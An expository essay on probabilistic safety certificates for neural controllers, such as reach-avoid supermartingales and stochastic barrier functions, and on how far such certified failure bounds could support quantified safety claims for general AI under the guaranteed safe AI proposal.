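# Probabilistic guarantees for neural controllers as a model for quantified safety claims about general AI

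## From a controller's failure probability to a safety claim about general AI

A probabilistic guarantee for a neural controller is a mathematical proof that a machine steered by a neural network will do its task safely with at least a stated probability. Control theory, the engineering study of how to steer systems that change over time, has long produced proofs of stability and safety. Since about 2022, researchers have extended such proofs to controllers learned by trial and error. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner et al., 2022) proved that a network trained to balance a pendulum under random disturbances would succeed with probability at least 92.1%. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops et al., 2024) proved bounds as high as 99.9999% on its test problems,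 the highest of which leaves a failure probability of at most one in a million.

Proposals for guaranteed safe AI would require the same kind of number for much more general systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and they want AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper bound on the probability that the system violates a safety specification or causes harm. Their examples include a household robot that must let no harm come to people, a medical diagnosis agent, and an agent that designs interventions to stabilize the climate. They argue that testing alone cannot supply the number with enough assurance, because an inference from tests holds only while the inputs in use resemble those in the tests. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safety precautions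 within a day of its release. They take older engineering as their model. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

The two claims have nearly the same wording. The control claim is that, given a model of the pendulum and its disturbances, and from any permitted starting position, the controller reaches its goal without first entering a forbidden region with probability at least 0.921. The AI claim would be that, given a model of the world, the system causes harm, as the specification defines it, with probability at most some small number. Both are certified probabilities, meaning bounds proved relative to a stated model, but the AI claim needs a model that includes far more.

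### States, actions and policies

A heating problem shows the parts of a control claim. *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) describes a building with several rooms and a heating system that can warm only one room at a time. A controller reads the temperatures at regular intervals and decides which room to heat, to keep every room within a prescribed range.

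The *state* is what one needs to know about the system now to predict what it will do next. Here, it is the temperature of each room and which room, if any, is receiving heat. The *action* is the command the controller issues. The *transition law* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and action. For the building, this law follows from an equation in which a room's next temperature is its present temperature plus the changes due to heat exchange with its neighbors and the outside air, the heater, and a random disturbance. Abate and his co-authors drew a new disturbance at each step from a normal distribution with mean zero. An assumption of this kind is called the *noise model*.

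A *policy* is a rule that picks an action from the state, and a neural controller is a policy in the form of a neural network. The networks in this field are small compared with language models; those of Žikelić and colleagues had two hidden layers of 128 units each. The next state is f(x, u, ω), where x is the present state, u = π(x) is the action that the policy π picks, and ω is the noise. Once the policy is fixed, x determines u, and the system becomes a random process that runs by itself. Engineers call it the *closed loop*, meaning the controller and its environment, each responding to the other over time. Safety is a property of the closed loop. For example, whether a command to heat the bedroom is safe depends on how warm the bedroom is and how fast it loses heat.

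A one-room version makes the arithmetic easy. Let the state be the number of degrees by which the room is too warm or too cold, and let the controller add u degrees (or remove them, if u is negative), so that the next state is x + u + noise. The policy u = −0.5x corrects half of the present error at each step, and the closed loop becomes

next state = 0.5 × state + noise.

Suppose the noise is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a deviation of 3 degrees or more counts as unsafe. If the current deviation is 2 degrees, the controller lowers the expected next deviation to 1, so the chance of an unsafe next state is about 2.3%. Without the controller, the expected deviation stays at 2 and the chance is about 16%.

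The chance of failure also depends on the length of time considered. If the room starts with no deviation, the chance that it becomes unsafe is 0.27% within one step and just under 1% within two. A guarantee therefore has to state its *horizon*, the number of steps or length of time it covers. Some guarantees cover a fixed number of steps, and others have no time limit.

Many tasks also have a goal, and the usual quantity for these is the *reach-avoid probability*, the probability of reaching a target set without first entering an unsafe set. In the one-room example, the target might be any deviation below half a degree. A run that starts at 2 succeeds if the deviation drops below 0.5 before it ever reaches 3. Badings and colleagues define the event as the existence of a time t at which the state is in the target set, with the state outside the unsafe set at every time up to and including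 t. A run fails if it enters the unsafe set first or never reaches the target, and the guarantee does not cover anything that happens after arrival. A reach-avoid specification requires a probability of at least some threshold ρ from every permitted starting state, so an average of ρ over starting states is not enough. If harm is the only concern, the target set can be left empty, as Žikelić and colleagues point out, and the same method then bounds the probability of ever entering the unsafe set.

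### From stochastic reachability to neural certificates

For a system without randomness, reachability is the yes-or-no question of whether the system will enter the unsafe set from a given start. Random disturbances turn the answer into a probability. Abate and colleagues showed in 2008 how to compute the probability of staying safe over a finite horizon by working backward from the end. At the final step, a state scores 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not. At each earlier step, an unsafe state again scores 0, while a safe state receives the average score of its possible successors, weighted by the transition law. The score this gives the starting state is exactly the probability of staying safe throughout. For the room that starts with no deviation, the score is 0.9973 with one step to go and about 0.990 with two. If the score is at least 1 − ε, the system is, in their phrase, "safe with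 at least probability 1 − ε". The same recursion can be used to design a controller by choosing the action with the best average score at each state. If a best action always exists, the resulting policy is the safest possible.

*Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (Summers and Lygeros, 2010) added the target set, which gave the reach-avoid problem its present form. Its examples came from fisheries management and finance. A follow-up, *A stochastic reach-avoid problem with random obstacles*, let the unsafe set move at random.

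The recursion needs a score for every state, and a room can have infinitely many temperatures. Researchers therefore approximated the continuous system by one with finitely many states. The approximation error builds up from step to step, so the number of states has to grow with the horizon. Žikelić and colleagues say this is why such methods apply only to fixed, finite horizons. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a later alternative, which is to look for a certificate, a function of the state whose existence proves the desired property, instead of building a finite approximation of the system. Control engineers have long used certificates to prove stability, usually writing them by hand from the physics of the system.

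Žikelić and his co-authors introduced a certificate called the reach-avoid supermartingale. Roughly, its expected value falls at every step until the system reaches the target, and the system can enter the unsafe set only if the value rises a long way. They represented this function as a second neural network and trained it together with the controller. Earlier neural certificates of this type could prove only that a system reaches its target with probability 1, and could not account for an unsafe set. The new certificates gave lower bounds, with no limit on the time horizon, on the probability that the system reaches the target while avoiding the unsafe set. These bounds were 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for the pendulum and 90.4% for a task of steering around two obstacles.

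This research is still active. *VeRecycle* (2025) calls reach-avoid specifications a common way to quantify the safety of control policies. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) extends the joint training of controller and certificate to continuous-time systems. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) proved that, with a suitable reward, the estimate of future reward that reinforcement learning already computes can serve as a certificate. Their theorem concerns properties that hold with probability 1, and their experiments used a small grid world.

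### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Alessandro Abate, first author on the 2008 paper, also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with sixteen others, and much of the proposal will look familiar to a control theorist. It has three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces an auditable proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

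The world model is needed because harm depends on what an output causes in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that without one, a verifier can check only relations between inputs and outputs. It could establish that a program never prints a certain string, but it couldn't establish that the program's advice never injures anyone without a model of what people do with that advice.

An appendix to the paper makes the definition formal. It starts from a set A of actions, a set S of world states and a set O of observations, and then defines four objects:

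- A policy π chooses an action on the basis of the past observations and actions. Π is the set of all policies.
- A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. M is the set of all world models.
- A safety specification ψ takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1.
- A verifier V takes a policy and a world model and computes or estimates that number. Its output is a set of possible values, for instance an interval.

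A guaranteed safe AI system then consists of a policy, a world model, a specification and a verifier whose output lies in some permissible set. The world model may return many distributions for a single state and action, so a modeler who cannot commit to one can include several. ψ need not be a probability, although the probability of avoiding harm is the natural choice.

The main text states further conditions in words. The specification should encode criteria of acceptable risk for society, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover all future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should allow too many possible outcomes rather than too few.

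### A verified controller meets the definition

The pendulum controller fits the formal definition without changes. Let S be the set of possible combinations of angle and speed, and let A be the set of forces the motor can apply. Each observation is the full state, and the policy doesn't depend on the past. For each state and action, the world model returns a set containing only one distribution over the next state, which is determined by the equation of motion and the noise model. Let ψ(π, m) be the reach-avoid probability from the worst permitted starting state.

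The verifier searches for a supermartingale certificate with threshold ρ. If it finds one, it outputs the interval from ρ to 1. If time runs out, the algorithm of Žikelić and colleagues returns "Unknown", which is equivalent to the uninformative interval from 0 to 1. If all values above 0.92 are declared permissible, a controller certified at that threshold meets the formal definition of a guaranteed safe AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from Level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. A verifier that gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, as this one does, is at Level 9, and they require at least Level 8 for strong guarantees.

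The condition that the model cover every relevant effect is also easy to meet here, because the specification mentions only angle and speed and the model contains both. For the household robot, it is hard to meet. If the specification is that no person may be harmed, the relevant effects include burns, falls and anything a small child might do when the robot enters the room, and the model has to describe all of them. The formal definition puts no limit on what a state may contain, so S can hold two numbers or a description of the world economy without any change in notation. Dalrymple and his co-authors acknowledge that writing specifications, which is routine for automated controllers, becomes harder as systems operate in more open-ended settings. A chatbot that must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, since the harm depends on diverse facts about the world.

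Proponents draw the comparison with control themselves. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a research programme on mathematical guarantees for AI, which has lately turned toward tools for modeling and verification. The programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, lists reach-avoid supermartingales among the certificates those tools should handle, and neural controllers among the systems to verify. Her example of a specification is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to the system doing nothing. She expects certificates to be most useful where a direct proof may be infeasible, as with a neural network that controls a power grid, because a certificate is hard to find but comparatively easy to check.

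The form of the control claim therefore carries over to general AI, as people who know both fields intend, but the number does not necessarily keep its meaning. A bound of 92.1% applies to a physical pendulum only to the extent that the pendulum and its disturbances behave as the model assumes, which can be tested in a laboratory. To judge whether such a number would be meaningful for an open-ended agent working among people who respond to it, we need to know which conditions make it meaningful in control theory and whether the agent meets them.

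## How a failure probability is certified

Computing a failure probability directly requires following every path the system might take until the end of its time horizon. A supermartingale certificate requires reasoning only about single steps. It assigns a number to every state, low where the system starts and high where it is unsafe, and the proof shows that this number does not increase on average from one step to the next. *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2022) points out that such conditions are static, so they bound the system's behavior over time without simulation.

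A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. One example is the fortune of a gambler who plays only games that favor the casino. If the gambler starts with $1 and cannot go into debt, the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1%. A certificate uses the same reasoning to bound the chance that a machine ever reaches an unsafe state.

### The safety version

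Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven approach for safety quantification of non-linear stochastic systems*, give a compact statement for systems that move in discrete steps. Suppose that a function B of the state has three properties:

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every state x.
- B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state.
- From every safe state x, the expected value of B at the next step is at most B(x) + c, for some constant c ≥ 0.

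Then the probability that the system, starting from x₀, enters the unsafe set within T steps is at most B(x₀) + cT. Control theorists call B a stochastic barrier function. The result goes back to Harold Kushner's work in the 1960s.

The proof in Steinhardt and Tedrake's *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* treats the system as frozen once it becomes unsafe. This does not change which runs fail, but it ensures that any run that fails within T steps is still unsafe at step T. The expected value of B starts at B(x₀) and grows by at most c per step, so at step T it is at most B(x₀) + cT. At that step, B is at least 1 in every failed run and at least 0 in every other run, so if 5% of runs failed, the average of B would be at least 0.05. In general, the fraction of runs that fail cannot exceed this average (Markov's inequality), so the probability of failure within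 T steps is at most B(x₀) + cT.

With c = 0, B would be a true supermartingale along every run, and the bound B(x₀) would hold for all time. Steinhardt and Tedrake explain why this condition is usually too strict. If noise still acts on the system at the point where the controller is meant to hold it, no useful B can meet the condition, because a disturbance can only raise B from its lowest value. The constant c allows for this rise, but it makes the bound grow with T.

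### Two certificates for the same system

The one-room example again has next state = 0.5 × state + noise, but the noise is now smaller, normal with standard deviation 0.1. The room starts with no deviation, and a deviation of 1 or more in either direction is unsafe.

The simplest candidate is B(x) = x², which is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state. Its expected value at the next step is (0.5x)² + 0.1², or 0.25x² + 0.01, so the expected rise is 0.01 − 0.75x², which is at most 0.01. Since B(0) = 0, the probability of failure within T steps is at most 0.01T. This bound is 10% for 10 steps, but it is useless for 100 steps because it reaches 100%.

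Now take B(x) = exp(30x²)/exp(30), where the division makes B equal to 1 at a deviation of 1. Steinhardt and Tedrake searched among functions of this exponential type and gave a formula for their expected value under normal noise. In one dimension, if the next state has mean m and variance s², the expected value of exp(a × next state²) is

exp(am²/(1 − 2as²)) / √(1 − 2as²).

Here a = 30, m = 0.5x and s² = 0.01, so 1 − 2as² = 0.4 and the expected value is 1.581 × exp(18.75x²). The expected rise of B is then

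(1.581 × exp(18.75x²) − exp(30x²)) × e⁻³⁰.

This is largest at x = 0, where it equals 0.581 × e⁻³⁰. Since B(0) = e⁻³⁰, the probability of failure within T steps is at most (1 + 0.581T) × e⁻³⁰, which is about 5.5 × 10⁻¹² for T = 100.

Both calculations use the same controller, noise and horizon. The results differ because at a deviation of 0.1, the size of one ordinary disturbance, x² is a hundredth of its value at failure, while the exponential function is about a ten-trillionth of its value at failure. With x², small, harmless fluctuations therefore raise the certified bound on the failure probability to 1 within 100 steps.

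The certified failure probability also depends on which inequality is used. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) uses a sharper bound, due to Kushner, in continuous time. This bound also accounts for how strongly the system pulls B down when B is high. Its discrete-time counterpart lowers the certified failure probability for x² from 100% to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

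For a system this simple, one can also estimate the true probability. The state at every step is normally distributed with a standard deviation of at most 0.116, so an unsafe state is more than 8.6 standard deviations from the mean. Adding up the probability of an unsafe state at each of 100 steps gives less than 5 × 10⁻¹⁶.

| How the bound is obtained | Failure within 100 steps, at most |
|---|---|
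| x² | 1 |
| x² with the sharper inequality | 0.63 |
| exp(30x²)/exp(30) | 5.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| exp(35x²)/exp(35) | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Direct calculation | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Every row is correct for the same room, provided the noise is normal. The certified number therefore depends on the certificate as well as the system. A high bound on the probability of failure is not evidence that a system is dangerous, since a better certificate might lower it by many orders of magnitude. Comparing the bounds for two systems also doesn't show which is safer, so someone who chose between controllers, or between AI systems, by their certified probabilities could choose the less safe one.

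### Adding a target

The reach-avoid version also has to show that the system arrives. Write p for the required probability of success. Žikelić and colleagues define a reach-avoid supermartingale as a continuous function V of the state that meets four conditions:

- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every permitted starting state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- There is a fixed ε > 0 such that, from every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V at the next step is at most V(x) − ε.

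If such a function V exists, then with probability at least p the system reaches the target without first entering the unsafe set. Certifying 90% requires V to be at least 10 at every unsafe state, and certifying 99% requires it to be at least 100.

In the proof, a run ends when it reaches the target or V reaches 1/(1 − p). Until then, V falls by at least ε per step on average. Since V starts at 1 or less and cannot go below 0, the run lasts at most 1/ε steps on average, and the chance that it never ends is zero. By the gambler's argument, the chance that V reaches 1/(1 − p) is at most 1 − p. A run cannot become unsafe unless V rises that high, so it reaches the target safely with probability at least p. Žikelić and his co-authors use two standard results, the supermartingale convergence theorem to show that the run ends and a maximal inequality to bound the chance that V reaches 1/(1 − p).

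The guarantee holds without a time limit because the decrease condition does not apply inside the target, where persistent noise would make it impossible to satisfy. The proof therefore doesn't need the allowance c.

In the one-room example, let the target be any deviation below 0.25 and the starting deviation be at most 0.5. The function V(x) = 4x² is at most 1 at the start and at least 4 at every unsafe state, and 1/(1 − p) = 4 gives p = 75%. The expected value of V at the next step is x² + 0.04, so the expected fall is 3x² − 0.04, which is at least 0.1475 everywhere outside the target. The room therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 75%, and a run takes fewer than seven steps on average. An exponential function again gives a much stronger guarantee. V(x) = exp(30x² − 7.5) is 1 at a deviation of 0.5 and e²²·⁵ at a deviation of 1, which lowers the certified probability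 of failure from 25% to about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

### How a neural certificate is trained and checked

A person can guess a good certificate for one room but can hardly guess one for a pendulum steered by a neural network. One option is to restrict B to a family of functions that a solver can search efficiently. Mathiesen and colleagues use piecewise linear functions, and their solver looks for the one that minimizes B(x₀) + cT. Žikelić and colleagues instead train their networks, V and the controller, in a loop between two programs, a *learner* and a *verifier*.

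Before the loop begins, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the controller alone, with a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set. The learner then adjusts both networks to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly V violates the conditions at a finite set of states. The decrease condition involves the expected value of V at the next step, which the learner estimates by averaging over randomly drawn disturbances. The condition V(x) ≥ 0 needs no training, because the last layer of V's network can output only positive numbers.

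A low loss at these states proves nothing about the infinitely many others, so the verifier divides the state space into a grid of cells and uses Lipschitz constants to extend results from the grid points to the states between them. A function's Lipschitz constant limits how much its output can change per unit change in its input. Let L_V, L_π and L_f be the constants of the certificate, the controller and the transition function f, and suppose every state lies within distance τ of a grid point.

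Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes V by at most L_V × τ. It also changes the controller's action by at most L_π × τ, and hence the next state by at most L_f × (L_π + 1) × τ for the same disturbance. The value of V at the next state then changes by at most L_V times this amount. In total, the move can reduce the expected fall in V by at most τK, where

K = L_V × (L_f × (L_π + 1) + 1).

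If V falls by more than τK at every relevant grid point, it must also fall at all states in between. In the one-room example, V(x) = 4x² changes by at most 8 per unit of deviation between −1 and 1, and its expected next value by at most 2, so one can use 10 in place of K. With τ = 0.01, the fall at each relevant grid point must then exceed 0.1. The smallest is a little over 0.13, at the grid points next to the target's edge, so a few hundred grid points are enough to verify the whole interval.

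The learner estimates the expected value of V from samples, but an estimate might be too low, so the verifier computes an upper limit instead. It splits the range of the noise into small intervals and finds an upper limit on V over each one by passing lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer. It then multiplies each upper limit by the probability of its interval and adds the results, which gives a sum at least as large as the true expected value. The same technique gives an upper limit on V in every cell that contains starting states and a lower limit in every cell that contains unsafe ones.

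If all the checks succeed, the algorithm returns the guarantee. Otherwise, the verifier adds the states that violated a condition to the learner's training set and refines the grid, and the loop starts again. A finer grid makes τK smaller and the test easier to pass. Networks with small Lipschitz constants have the same effect, so the learner's loss also penalizes networks that change too steeply.

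### Which parts are proof and which are search

The guarantee rests on two theorems. The first derives the probability from the four conditions, and the second derives the conditions at all states from the checks on the grid. Everything else, including the initial reinforcement learning, the random samples, the size of the networks and the choice of counterexamples, is part of the search for a certificate. The search may fail to find one, but it cannot produce a false certificate that passes a correct check. Abate similarly distinguishes training, which uses samples of the model's behavior, from checking, which uses full knowledge of the model. The guarantee therefore holds no matter who or what proposes the certificate, as long as the checker and the model are right.

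A failed search, however, gives little information about the controller. Žikelić and colleagues gave their controllers only 20 rounds of initial training, then searched for certificates without changing the controllers. The search failed on all three tasks. When the loop could also adjust the controller, it certified 96.7% for the two-dimensional system after four iterations and 80.9% for the obstacle task after three, but it still failed on the pendulum. The failures alone do not show whether the original controllers were unsafe or were safe in a way that the method could not prove.

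The older certificates prove only that a system reaches its target. When the researchers derived a safety bound from such a certificate afterward, they got 47.9% instead of 92.1% for the pendulum, and 83.4% instead of 93.3% for the two-dimensional system. The comparison shows how much the search objective matters, though part of the gap may reflect better control, because each method trained its own controller.

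### Which conditions certify most

Researchers have proposed several sets of conditions for the reach-avoid problem, and the choice between them affects the result even when the system and the type of network stay the same. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang et al., 2025) compares them in theory and in experiments. All of them are sound (they never certify a success probability above the true one), but in general none is complete (able to certify every probability below the true one).

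The most restrictive set of conditions combines a safety certificate for all time with a separate function that shows progress toward the target. It can succeed only if the system has a positive chance of staying safe forever, so it cannot certify a system that will almost surely leave the safe set eventually, even one that nearly always reaches its target first. The conditions of Žikelić and colleagues avoid this problem, but they assume a bounded region that the system can never leave, whatever the noise. Many systems can leave any bounded region, and V then needs extra conditions outside the one chosen.

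A newer alternative puts a lower bound on the probability of success. It uses a bounded function h that is at most 1 on the target and at most 0 on unsafe states. Elsewhere, h is at most λ times its expected value at the next step, for some λ below 1. The value h(x₀) is then a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability from x₀, which is the probability of reaching the target without first entering an unsafe state. For a single starting state, some function h gives a bound as close to the true probability as desired, so any remaining gap comes from the search for h.

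Cao and colleagues tested the newer conditions on a two-dimensional system that Žikelić and colleagues had also studied. With networks of two hidden layers of four units each, the conditions of Žikelić and colleagues certified 60% but not 80%, while the newer conditions certified 80%. With eight units per layer, both certified 80%. The failed attempt at 80% was therefore not enough to show whether the system, the conditions or the network caused it.

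The learn-and-check loop found no neural-network certificate for two other systems within its limit of ten iterations. For one of them, a predator-prey model, a search over polynomials certified 90% in about six seconds using semidefinite programming, a standard optimization method. That method works only for systems described by polynomials, which excludes most neural controllers. The learn-and-check loop can handle non-polynomial systems, but it is not guaranteed to finish, and Cao and colleagues report that counterexamples do not always improve the next candidate.

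### Training that ends in a proof

*Training with Hard Constraints* (February 2026) uses an exact check as the training loss instead of an approximation. The method divides the state space into cells and computes the worst possible violation of the certificate conditions in each. The loss is the weighted sum of these violations, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. Because the systems run in continuous time, the decrease condition applies to the rate at which the expected value of V changes at each instant. This rate depends on the slope and curvature of the network, and the method computes limits on both.

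The method certified existing controllers at a required probability of 95% for systems with up to five state variables, while an earlier method ran out of memory at three. It also trained controllers and certificates together for four systems. One was a model of the XV-15, an experimental NASA aircraft with tilting rotors, which had to move from near-hover to forward flight. Training took about 23 hours. All four controllers succeeded in every simulated run, so the certified 95% probably understates how well they perform in their models.

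For larger systems, the paper offers a variant that checks the conditions only at random states. With a million samples, it handled a system with ten variables in about a minute and a half and reported a probability of 99.9994%. That figure follows only if the conditions hold at every state, which nobody has checked. The theorem establishes, with very high confidence, only that a random state has at most a 0.013% chance of violating them. Networks given only ordinary training violated at least one condition in every case the researchers tried.

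### Value functions as certificates

Abate and colleagues (May 2026) use discounting to prove that a value function can serve as a certificate. Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ < 1 for every step of delay. Suppose the policy earns a reward of 1 at every step once it reaches a goal region, which it never leaves. The longer the policy takes to reach the region from a given state, the lower that state's value. Each step brings the goal one step closer on average, so the rewards are discounted less and the expected value rises. The highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ), and subtracting the value function from it gives a nonnegative function that falls in expectation, as a certificate should.

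The theorem also shows that if the policy needs at most H steps on average to reach the goal, the function falls by at least (1 − γ) × γ^(H−1) per step. For γ = 0.99 and H = 100, this is about 0.0037, enough to satisfy a strict decrease condition. The result extends to tasks such as visiting a place again and again, which belong to a class called ω-regular properties. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) studies certificates for this class, and *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) studies models whose transition probabilities depend on parameters.

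If this approach scales, finding a certificate would mean evaluating a policy and checking the result, without a separate constrained search. However, the theorem assumes an exact value function, while a network trained by reinforcement learning only approximates one, and the approximation still has to pass a check at every state. Abate and colleagues avoided this difficulty on their grid world by solving for the value function exactly, and they confirmed the results with PRISM, a standard program for verifying probabilistic models. The theorem also covers only policies that succeed with probability 1, so it does not yet give a bound such as 92.1% for a controller that sometimes fails.

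## What the certified number assumes

In the one-room example, the certified failure probability of 5.5 × 10⁻¹² within 100 steps holds for normal noise with standard deviation 0.1. The proof does not show that the disturbances in an actual room follow that distribution.

### A gust that the noise model leaves out

Suppose the disturbances are normal except that each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a gust through an open window, which moves the temperature by a further 2 degrees, up or down with equal probability. The variance of the noise (the square of its standard deviation) rises only from 0.0100 to 0.0104, and an engineer who recorded 1,000 steps would have about a 90% chance of seeing no gust. But a gust almost always carries the room past the limit of 1 degree, so the probability of failure within 100 steps is roughly the probability of at least one gust, which is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or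 about 1%. This is nearly two billion times the certified figure.

The exponential certificate fails because it rises too steeply. B(x) = exp(30x²)/exp(30) is 1 at a deviation of 1 degree and about 10³⁹ at 2 degrees. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a 2-degree deviation at the next step adds more than 10³⁵ to the expected value of B, and an allowance c of that size makes the bound useless.

The quadratic certificate is valid again if c is raised from 0.01 to 0.0104. As long as the noise has mean zero, the expected value of x² at the next step is 0.25x² plus the variance, whatever the shape of the distribution. The larger c raises the bound for 10 steps from 10% to 10.4%, and the sharper inequality's bound for 100 steps from 63% to 65%.

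That bound is weak because it uses only the noise's mean and variance. Noise that is usually zero but equals plus or minus 1 degree in 1.04% of steps also has mean zero and variance 0.0104. Under that noise, a room that starts with no deviation stays there until the first shock and then fails, which happens within 100 steps with probability 65%. A proof that uses only the mean and variance therefore cannot certify a failure probability below 65%. Going from there down to 5.5 × 10⁻¹² depends on the assumption that large disturbances are as rare as they are under a normal distribution. Control theorists have generalized the quadratic certificate's advantage by proving bounds that hold for whole sets of distributions.

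A modeler who knows about the gusts can repair the exponential certificate by capping B at 1. A gust can then raise B by at most 1, which adds 1/10,000 to c, and the bound for 100 steps becomes 1%, almost exactly the true value. The technique can handle gusts as long as the model includes them.

Real wind has heavy tails. *On the statistics of wind gusts* analyzes 275 hours of measurements from the North Sea coast of Germany. About five times a day, wind speed rose by 5.6 meters per second within four seconds, a change of seven standard deviations. Under a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, such a rise would occur about once in 500 years. Most technical and meteorological work nevertheless assumes that fluctuations are normally distributed, according to *Small and Large Scale Fluctuations in Atmospheric Wind Speeds*.

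Observation alone could hardly justify the certified figure for the room. If disturbances large enough to cause failure occurred once in about 18 trillion steps, the figure would double. Ruling that out with 95% confidence would require observing some 50 trillion steps without such a disturbance, which would take 100 million years at one reading a minute. The assumption about how often large disturbances occur therefore needs another basis, such as a physical reason why they cannot occur.

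If an assumption is false, the proof no longer holds, but the system may still be safe. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that, at each step, moves 0.01 toward its target with probability three quarters and otherwise slips back 0.01. Its distance to the target falls by 0.005 per step on average, so the distance can serve as a certificate that requires that decrease. If part of the route turns out to be a hill where slips are more likely, the average decrease there is less than 0.005 and the certificate is invalid. But if the hill is gentle, the robot still makes progress on average, and a certificate requiring a smaller decrease would prove that it arrives.

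### When doubt about the model outweighs the proof

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how doubt of this kind affects very small probabilities. They were concerned with catastrophes, including the fear that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability given that the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

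P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where P(X | A) is the probability of X given A. The report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. The total is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

For a certified controller, X is a failure within the horizon, and A requires the world model to be adequate. Ord and his co-authors call a model adequate if it predicts the relevant features with the precision needed, so a model that is strictly false can still be adequate. If there is a 0.1% chance that the model is inadequate, and a 10% chance of failure in that case, the second term is 10⁻⁴. The total risk is then very nearly 10⁻⁴ too, whether the certified bound is 5.5 × 10⁻¹² or, with the better certificate, 1.6 × 10⁻¹³.

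The same doubt about the model hardly affects weaker guarantees. The pendulum controller's bound of 92.1% allows a failure probability of up to 7.9%, and the doubt raises this by about 0.002 percentage points. But for a bound of 99.9999%, the doubt contributes a hundred times the failure probability that the proof allows.

Ord and colleagues argue that when P(X | A) is extremely low, the doubt is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost any other value is higher. This is less clear for certificates, because their bounds are often loose and a loose bound has more room to absorb errors in the model than a very low one. For example, the quadratic bound of 63% was still above the true risk after the gusts appeared, even though its proof no longer applied.

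### Where the two probabilities could come from

Ord and colleagues divide A into three claims: the background theory is adequate, the model built from it is adequate, and the calculations are correct. As a rough guide to P(not A) for scientific papers, they cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. They also consider one in a thousand a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in a single simple calculation.

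Machine-checked proofs nearly eliminate errors of calculation, as experience with verified software shows. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, translates source code into machine instructions. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) found that its known bugs were all in the specification or in code that users had to trust without proof, and none were in the verified parts. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) found thirteen vulnerabilities that formal verification had missed in two cryptographic libraries, nine of them in unverified code. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an encryption routine that passed all its proof checks but was correct only for the smallest of the standard's parameter sets. Ordinary tests on the larger sets exposed the error.

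Most of the doubt about a certified controller therefore concerns the model and the specification. Even experts working with well-understood physics can leave something out of a model. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model omitted the reaction of one ingredient, lithium-7.

P(X | not A) is harder to estimate because it averages over every way the model might be wrong. In the one-room example, a small error in the heat-loss figure would barely change the failure probability, and occasional gusts would bring it to 1%. If someone had wired the controller backward, so that each deviation grew by half at every step, failure would be nearly certain. The 10% used above reflects a judgment about how likely each of these errors is.

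The risk can also be very low even when the argument for safety is unsound. One analysis put the risk that an American accelerator would produce a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Five years after the machine started, two researchers noticed that the argument treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would be here to observe the opposite. Their corrected analysis put the risk even lower, below 10⁻¹² per year.

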